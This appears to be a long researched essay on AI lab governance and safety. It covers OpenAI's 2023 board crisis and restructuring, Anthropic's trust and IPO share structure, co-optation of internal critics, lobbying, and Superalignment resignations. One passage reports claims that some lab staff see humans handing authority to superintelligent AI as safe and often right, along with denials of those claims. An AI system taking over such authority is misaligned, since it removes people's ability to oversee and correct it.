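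Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. If she is right, the directors had authority but lacked information, and could not supervise safety work that they knew about only from Altman's description.

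In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the next board found that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. That fits the directors' own accounts, in which they complained that they could not believe what Altman told them, about safety or anything else.

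### The five days

- **Friday 17 November.** The board dismissed Altman on a video call. Its public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft had heard the news only minutes before the public did.
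- **Saturday 18 November.** OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. According to Sutskever, the directors also talked that weekend with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The idea soon collapsed.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman came to the office to negotiate, without success, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there.
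- **Monday 20 November.** Employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft, they wrote, had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late that night, already the 22nd on the American east coast, the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, alongside the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman accepted an investigation and gave up his own seat, which he regained the following March.

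### Why the staff's leverage worked against the board

AI staff are powerful because they are hard to replace, and they can use that power for any cause they share. In November 2023, OpenAI employees used it to push for Sam Altman's return. More than nine in ten signed the letter demanding it, so many of the people working on safety must have signed too.

Money was one reason employees signed. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and an employee who had never sold a share could lose a fortune over a decision nobody had explained. But money was probably not the only reason, because many employees liked Altman and had worked for years on products they now expected to fall apart. Some later told Business Insider that hardly anybody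 wanted to work at Microsoft and that they had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

The OpenAI employees' threat to leave could work even if it was a bluff. If the company was worth $86 billion and would be worth almost nothing without its staff, a 10% chance that they meant it amounted to an expected loss of about $8.6 billion. The directors owed their duty to humanity, so they could in principle have accepted that loss. The employees' letter complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

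Microsoft's offer made that position very hard to defend. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so if the staff moved there too, they could build the same models with no nonprofit board above them. The directors would then have destroyed the organisation they controlled without slowing the work much. Even someone who cared only about safety therefore had reason to give in.

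The board lost allies by saying so little about its decision. It had reason to be discreet because its best evidence came from executives who still worked for Altman, but employees heard only one vague sentence about candour. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He seriously misjudged the people whose cooperation the board needed. If the directors had had examples and a credible successor ready on Friday, they might have split the staff, though they would still have faced the share sale and Microsoft.

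Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They asked governments to regulate instead.

### OpenAI's change of form

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would keep shares in it. Investors wanted the change. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut its promised funding sharply if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

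In April 2025, twelve former employees opposed the plan in a brief they asked the court to consider in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to recruit people. Candidates had taken jobs partly because a charity would have the final say. The group could no longer threaten to resign, but they had first-hand evidence, which outsiders lacked, of what the company had promised its staff.

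The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had more power. Both are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for charitable purposes, and either could have sued to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, citing discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders. The brief may have helped persuade the attorneys general, but they had begun their inquiries before it was filed.

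OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises enough over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits and the nonprofit's claim to all profits above those limits.

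The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general attached further conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' profits against it.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
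- OpenAI must warn the Delaware attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These rules are clearer than the ones the directors had in 2023, and a state official can enforce them. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the deal took effect, so any foundation director except Kolter who wanted to overrule the company would usually have to overrule a decision he or she had helped to make.

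In his suit against OpenAI, Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case ended without settling whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. The trial brought out sworn testimony about the 2023 crisis, which no employee or director had been able to publish in full before.

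OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may still change. A critic told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the terms if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. Investors now expect the share sale in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

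DeepMind's founders sought a similar structure when Google already owned their company. Google had agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but the board achieved little. The founders then spent several years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal form used by charities, so that no single company would control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. It owned all the shares, paid for the research, and had waived more than £1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019. The founders could have resigned, but they could not have taken the company with them. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

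### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders began designing a safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before they had a product to sell. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may give up some profit for the public good. But the law does not make them accountable to the public, and shareholders normally elect them. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic.

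Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets out the trust's original rules. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trustees received a special class of shares that let them choose a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. This was meant to make directors answer to somebody other than investors in extreme cases, such as deciding whether to test a dangerous model properly or be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business.

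Anthropic's founders regarded its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an experiment, so they added a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this cast doubt on the whole arrangement, since Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

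Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, sees the failsafe as a strength. He describes the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic as self-appointed guardians who decide how much of other people's money to sacrifice. He finds only one earlier case, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by selling their Unilever investments, and Unilever passed the Israeli business to a local owner who continued the sales. Fried concludes that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission, so investors are sensible to want a way to remove such guardians.

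His argument is strongest when guardians misjudge what they can achieve, as OpenAI's directors did. But a safeguard that investors can remove whenever it costs them too much will fail in the very cases it is meant for. Its value therefore depends heavily on how large a majority investors need to remove it, and who makes up that majority.

For years outsiders could not properly check how control of Anthropic was divided. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter, its basic legal document. At the time, the trust chose four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant. Common shareholders chose two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares chose one. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such rule had to be in the secret trust agreement. The charter required Anthropic to notify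 the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the trust could also block important decisions, but on undisclosed terms.

### What the stock-market filing changed

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's shares into five classes, which almost entirely separates ownership from control.

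| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote at most | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the remaining directors | No |
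| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' one Class F share matters most for ordinary votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company but control more than half of the general vote, and they would keep that majority after giving most of their shares away. If a majority of them cannot agree, their votes follow the public's. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

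An activist fund could not repeat at Anthropic what Engine No. 1 did at Exxon. The rule that prevents this applies whether the fund wants higher profits or more caution.

The trust looks secure against investors but less so against Anthropic's founders and employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that these two groups together can overrule it. If the trustees and founders disagreed about a dangerous model, the employees might have to choose between them. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in 2023, with a share sale pending, and sided with the founder. Anthropic's employees might choose differently, since many joined because of its mission. But they also own shares, which a listing makes much easier to sell and to price every day.

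The trustees' expertise has changed as well. The first five included Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. By October 2026 the four serving trustees were global health charity head Neil "Buddy" Shah, national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former central banker Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have run large institutions or advised governments, experience that would be valuable in a crisis, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

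According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing shows that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, want corporate law to require such a committee at AI startups. This would at least stop a future board from abolishing the committee.

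*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, adds that the trust's control exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. After most founders leave and their special share lapses, the board will split into three groups elected in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder.

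Investors did not seem to mind. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares, some on behalf of existing owners, at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million, including about 956 million new shares that would bring it about $79 billion before fees. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic scheduled trading on Nasdaq to begin on 19 November and the sale to close on the 20th. It also gave the banks 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares.

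### When does formal power hold?

A board's power is weakest when the people it governs can leave and take the business with them. Exxon's board could replace its chief executive and the company would still own its oil fields. When OpenAI's board replaced Altman, the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to the technology. The scarcity of researchers gives worried staff influence at AI labs, but it also weakens a worried board, which can impose an expensive decision only if enough staff would stay to carry it out.

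Law can make up for some of this. OpenAI's nonprofit lost the fight over Altman, but two years later it kept formal control of the company because two state officials could have stopped the restructuring, so outsider pressure supported an insider structure. Anthropic has never been a charity, so charity law gives those officials no comparable power over it. Delaware lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation or $2 million worth of its shares, whichever is less, sue if directors fail to balance profit with its public purpose. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough. But courts usually defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, and "responsible development" is vague enough to cover most decisions.

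A public benefit charter mainly protects directors who already want to give up profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's high offer simply because they distrusted him. He said a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

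Anthropic's founders passed one test when they refused the Pentagon's terms, but they made that decision themselves. The trust has not publicly forced such a decision on them. If it tried to delay a major model against their wishes, it would need directors willing to replace the chief executive, a reason they could explain publicly at once, and enough researchers prepared to work for his successor. OpenAI's board had the willing directors but lacked the other two.

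## Does working inside blunt criticism?

If Anthropic's trustees ever clash with its founders, the trustees will need researchers who are willing to oppose people they have worked with for years. Those years might have made the researchers less willing to do so. But people who work at a lab also learn things that outsiders don't know, and what they learn might make them less worried. The debate over whether to join a lab depends a good deal on which of these happens more often.

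### The domestication of dissenters

The best-known account of how working inside blunts criticism is about the Vietnam War. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and came to doubt the war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he wrote that senior officials had shut out many of the experts, and that a process he called the "domestication of dissenters" had neutralised the other doubters who stayed in government.

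Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own boss called him a "favorite dove", which Thomson admitted gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

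Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials stay silent on one issue to be effective on a later one, because objecting too often would lose them the reputation that makes people listen. If they resigned, they would lose even that chance. The White House also used its doubters for public relations, because they were good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on this, much of it meeting delegations of angry Quakers, clergymen and academics.

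Hirschman drew on this essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He thought official dissenters lose power because everyone knows in advance what they will say and can discount it. By agreeing to be team members, they also give up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. Hirschman saw that the excuse for staying gets better as the organisation gets more dangerous, since a moderate voice would matter most in the worst crisis. He accepted that this could be true, but it can justify staying however badly things go.

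Thomson could not know how the war would have gone without Ball, and he conceded that it might have worsened faster. He also thought American officials clung to their posts partly because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to return to. Safety researchers have an advantage over those officials because they can usually find another job in the field if they leave a lab.

### How a lab could soften its critics

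A lab's internal critics can be mild even if working there changes nobody's mind, because the people most hostile to the lab don't apply. Those who do join have a financial reason to want it to succeed. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, an employee with 20,000 shares would own $1.66 million of stock. A safety delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost that employee $166,000.

Giving shares away doesn't fully solve this. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an employee explained that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Suppose the employee with 20,000 shares pledges half of them and Anthropic pays its match in shares. The employee keeps 10,000 and charities receive 40,000. The same 10% fall would then cost the employee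 $83,000 and the charities $332,000. The pledge halves the selfish reason to oppose a delay, but someone who cares as much about the charities as about their own wealth has $415,000 at stake instead of $166,000.

Another Anthropic employee thought equity was a tiny part of the pressure on their judgement. They worried more about spending every day with colleagues who agree, having a stable high-status job and enjoying being in the know. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right, and social pressure would be harder to remove than equity.

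Employees may also speak more cautiously in public than in private. Some of this caution is contractual, as with the non-disparagement agreements that Anthropic once used and has since dropped. But a researcher who hopes to win an argument next year may keep quiet without any contract, which is another example of Thomson's trap. Finally, safety staff can reassure outsiders by working at a lab. A recruit, a customer or a senator may assume that a company with so many worried experts must have the problem under control, even if those experts think it doesn't.

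### The case against joining

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI labs, thinks this reassurance does serious harm. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building those abilities. If competition gets fiercer, managers can tell safety researchers to work on something else, and those who refuse may lose their jobs.

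Other opponents of joining argue that it weakens outside efforts, because the labs hire people who might otherwise have written laws, tested models independently or campaigned for a halt. They add that those who join have to limit their objections to keep their colleagues' goodwill, and that the most reckless company still determines how fast the industry moves. On this view, a lab can neutralise a critic without any bad intent, just by offering interesting work.

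Ellen directed much of the criticism at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose job board lists posts at AI labs as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. After Ellen complained by email, the charity removed one engineering job because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original listing had, but kept the others. A staff member replied that working at a lab can be the best step for some readers, even in a job that has nothing to do with safety. One reader asked whether such recommendations lend the labs some of the charity's good reputation. They probably do, since readers trust it to recommend jobs that help people.

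The usual defence of joining is that the lab will fill the post anyway, perhaps with somebody less worried. A commenter added that beliefs within a company tend to converge, so each employee who argues convincingly that AI could kill everyone makes the whole company more careful. The commenter also suspected that managers would find it easier to dismiss a warning from the safety team than one from an ordinary engineer, which fits Hirschman's point about predictable dissent. But this defence is only about what the person changes inside the lab. Joining could still be a mistake for a good researcher who would be only slightly better than the next candidate but would have been one of very few people doing a job outside.

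Ellen responds by considering the whole community instead of one career. If everyone worried about AI stopped endorsing lab jobs, the public would get a much clearer signal. That would take more coordination than the field has ever shown, and in the meantime each person has to decide alone.

### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that outcome. He wrote that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. One reader called the post a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

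Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks a leading lab can do some useful things much better than anybody else, such as studying the newest models and giving credible warnings about them. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighs its contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if the company did more harm than good, he might still join, because one employee's work can have a different effect from the company's. He joined despite granting that Anthropic may already have too much of the field's talent, which could lead to problems such as groupthink and less willingness to criticise the company.

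He also took precautions before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If the job keeps him from writing as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. After some thought, he accepted equity because of what he could donate, and for his own security and his family. He plans to live so that he could comfortably afford to quit or see the shares lose value.

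Holden Karnofsky makes a more practical case in an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Like Amodei, he thinks a company in the race can get rivals to copy its safety measures, especially if it makes them cheap. It can also tell the public how its models behave. He compares this to campaigns for cage-free eggs, where activists quickly got pledges from food companies because the change was cheap. The comparison also supports outside pressure, since those activists didn't work for the food companies. He does not think everyone worried about AI should join Anthropic, and he says nonprofits have a neutrality that he could never offer because he is married to one of Anthropic's founders.

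Karnofsky is hardly a silenced insider. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development, and that he says so constantly. But he added that saying so "doesn't seem to have much effect". That could be because, as he believes, the people who run other companies disagree. Hirschman would also expect a dissenter to have little effect when everyone already knows his views.

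### Do employees speak up?

Surveys of technology workers suggest that many see problems and that fewer can do much about them. In the 2019 British survey that Belfield cited, 59% of people working in AI had seen product decisions they thought could harm society. *It's about power* (2023), by David Widder and colleagues, draws on a survey of 115 software practitioners and interviews with 21 about their ethical concerns. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, partly because they couldn't risk their income. Staff at the leading AI labs are richer and more sought after than most of these people, so fear of poverty explains less of any silence there.

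Lab employees have criticised their employers quite openly. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs signed a statement supporting a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had challenged it, and said he was possibly risking his career. Several lab employees signed a call that month for a ban on superintelligence, according to a comment on Carlsmith's post. Carlsmith had not signed because he was unsure about its demand for strong public support, but said he still might. By October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies.

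So a job at a lab doesn't silence everyone. We can't tell from the public examples how many people kept quiet, and 100 signatures is few compared with the thousands of people the labs employed. But no official in Thomson's account signed a public statement against the war while still in office.

### What the labs lobby for

It is easier to see whether insiders speak up than whether they change what the company does. Lobbying is a fairly good place to look for an effect, because a company gives up far less by supporting a law than by stopping work on a model.

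SB 1047, the bill that the staff supported in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to punish poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and lawmakers made many of them. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

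A year later California passed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European rules. The companies also differed over whether federal law should override state rules. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI rules. That June Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on them. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. By November 2026 Amodei wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

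OpenAI's record supports the critics. It employed many worried people in 2024 and still lobbied against SB 1047, which some of them publicly supported. Anthropic's record is harder to judge because the changes it requested weakened the bill but might have made it more likely to pass. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith thought he would plausibly push harder for regulation than the company does. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky mostly declined to judge Anthropic's lobbying because he wasn't on the policy team, but he thought that campaigning for government licences to build AI would have lost the company credibility and failed to get them introduced. He may be right about the politics, but worried employees who leave lobbying to specialists give up one of the easiest ways to influence their company.

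Election spending is similarly split. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the former congressman who leads Public First Action, discussed the donations with Amodei in person, according to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*.

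The same article quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who calls Anthropic's efforts the most aggressive "regulatory capture" he has seen. He means that the company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Carson attributes such criticism mostly to envy. Anthropic could want a law both because it reduces risk and because it hurts competitors, and we can't tell from the donation which reason matters more. But a company that hired worried people only for show would be unlikely to pay to help elect politicians who might regulate it.

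### Where the staff's money goes

Worried employees can also use their pay to support people outside the company. One Anthropic employee in the LessWrong comments had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charities. Another comment mentioned very substantial gifts, most of them still confidential, that should produce results from 2026. Anthropic matches donations to ordinary charities of all kinds, including those that provide malaria nets and those that work on AI safety. American charities of this type may not campaign for candidates and can do only limited lobbying.

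If much of the money does go to AI safety, it could pay for researchers and campaigners who don't work for a lab. It could also spread the conflict of interest, because a safety group that gets most of its income from Anthropic's staff would have a reason to criticize the company less harshly and to hope that its share price doesn't fall. Too little information is public to tell how many groups are in that position.

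### The report on ceding authority

A dispute in November 2026 raised the possibility that Anthropic's staff had come to share a view that suits the company. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some employees broadly agree that people will end up giving superintelligent AI authority over them, and that doing so can be safe and is often right. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees agreed. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

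Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes handing government over to AI, but thinks AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei also complains that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", in effect accusing them of something like safety-washing.

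The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's chief had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction. In February, for example, he said society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and he has said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. But in 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources, which is harder to describe as a mere task.

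Employees who expect a safe handover have less reason to object when their company builds a system that could take charge. But there is only weak evidence that Anthropic taught them this view. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it. A slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, already described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Many employees may therefore have held the view before they joined, in which case the company selected people who already agreed and did not need to persuade them.

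### Telling co-optation from a change of mind

Roger Cohen warned Exxon about catastrophic warming in 1981 and later decided that the evidence was flimsy. It is hard for outsiders to work out why he changed his mind. They will have the same difficulty if a safety researcher at an AI lab becomes less worried, because the researcher has gained both information and a stake in the company, usually in the same month.

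Embedded evaluators could help separate the effect of inside information from the effect of being an employee. These are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company, so they would see much of what the staff see but own no shares. Suppose that new employees, new evaluators and similar people who stayed outside all put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Two years later, the employees say 15% and the outsiders still say 30%. If the evaluators have also moved to about 15%, the inside information probably persuaded both groups. If the evaluators are still near 30%, something about being an employee changed the employees' estimate, whether owning shares or spending time with colleagues. Evaluators can make friends and grow cautious too, so the comparison would miss some co-optation.

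Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. A weaker test needs only a dated record of what a person believed before joining. Few people leave a detailed one, but Carlsmith did. He wrote that no lab had an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. If he changes his mind about either, readers can ask him which test result or new method persuaded him, and see whether it also persuades people who own no Anthropic shares.

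## What do resignations achieve?

Carlsmith has also said in advance what might make him leave. If a safety researcher resigns, outsiders may learn something about the company, or at least that an insider thinks badly of it. That probably reduces the danger, but the company also loses a critic, which probably increases it. The researcher may also take their skills to a rival they trust more, which could either reduce or increase the danger. All three effects followed when much of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024.

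### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher, led it. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which Lawfare described as a significant commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over the four years, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew.

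OpenAI apparently didn't keep even this version. In May 2024 Fortune reported, from unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. The team's two leaders had left a week earlier. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November, did not criticize OpenAI publicly, but Leike wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". The claim about compute was unusually useful to outsiders because journalists could check it against a public promise.

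OpenAI dissolved the team. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report republished by techyes, but he also left that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in the spring, then told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the long-term dangers of AI at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained. He was counting from outside the company, and the figure depends on whose work is included. He thought people had given up one by one, without coordinating.

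The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the departures removed most of the people likely to resist Altman and left the rest afraid to speak. The same thing happened to Hirschman's railway, whose most demanding customers left first. But counting departures may overstate how much internal opposition OpenAI lost, because Leike had already lost the argument over computing power. When managers have stopped listening to an adviser, the adviser's departure may not make their next decision much worse.

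Eleven days after Leike explained his departure, OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee. Altman was a member until that September, when he stepped down, Zico Kolter became chair, and the committee gained power over releases. OpenAI also stopped using exit contracts to keep former staff quiet. Bad publicity may have helped bring about the new committee, though the board also had its own reasons to look more careful after the 2023 crisis. None of these changes gave safety researchers the computing power that Leike's team had wanted.

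### Moving to a rival

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and continued much the same research. Schulman followed him there in August, then moved in February 2025 to Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's startup. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI to start their company.

A move like Leike's helps the more careful lab, but it may leave the less careful one even less careful. An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose that two labs each employ 20 safety researchers and each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten more researchers would halve a lab's risk, and ten fewer would double it. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe is

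1 − (1 − 0.04)² ≈ 7.8%

Now suppose ten researchers move from the first lab to the second. The first lab's risk rises to 8% and the second's falls to 2%, so the combined risk becomes 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or about 9.8%. The move has increased the combined risk, even though the researchers now work for the lab they trust. But if managers at the first lab had been ignoring those ten, its risk stays at 4%, and the combined risk falls to about 5.9%.

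Leike's complaints suggest his case was closer to the second version. But the example leaves out the race between the labs. Safety research can also improve products, as RLHF did, so a safety researcher's arrival may help the new employer compete and push all the labs to move faster. One researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic came to think both companies were racing.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

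Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates the post to Monday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, date it to 9 September. The post's identification number, which encodes the time, shows that it went up at 00:04 GMT on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday afternoon in San Francisco.

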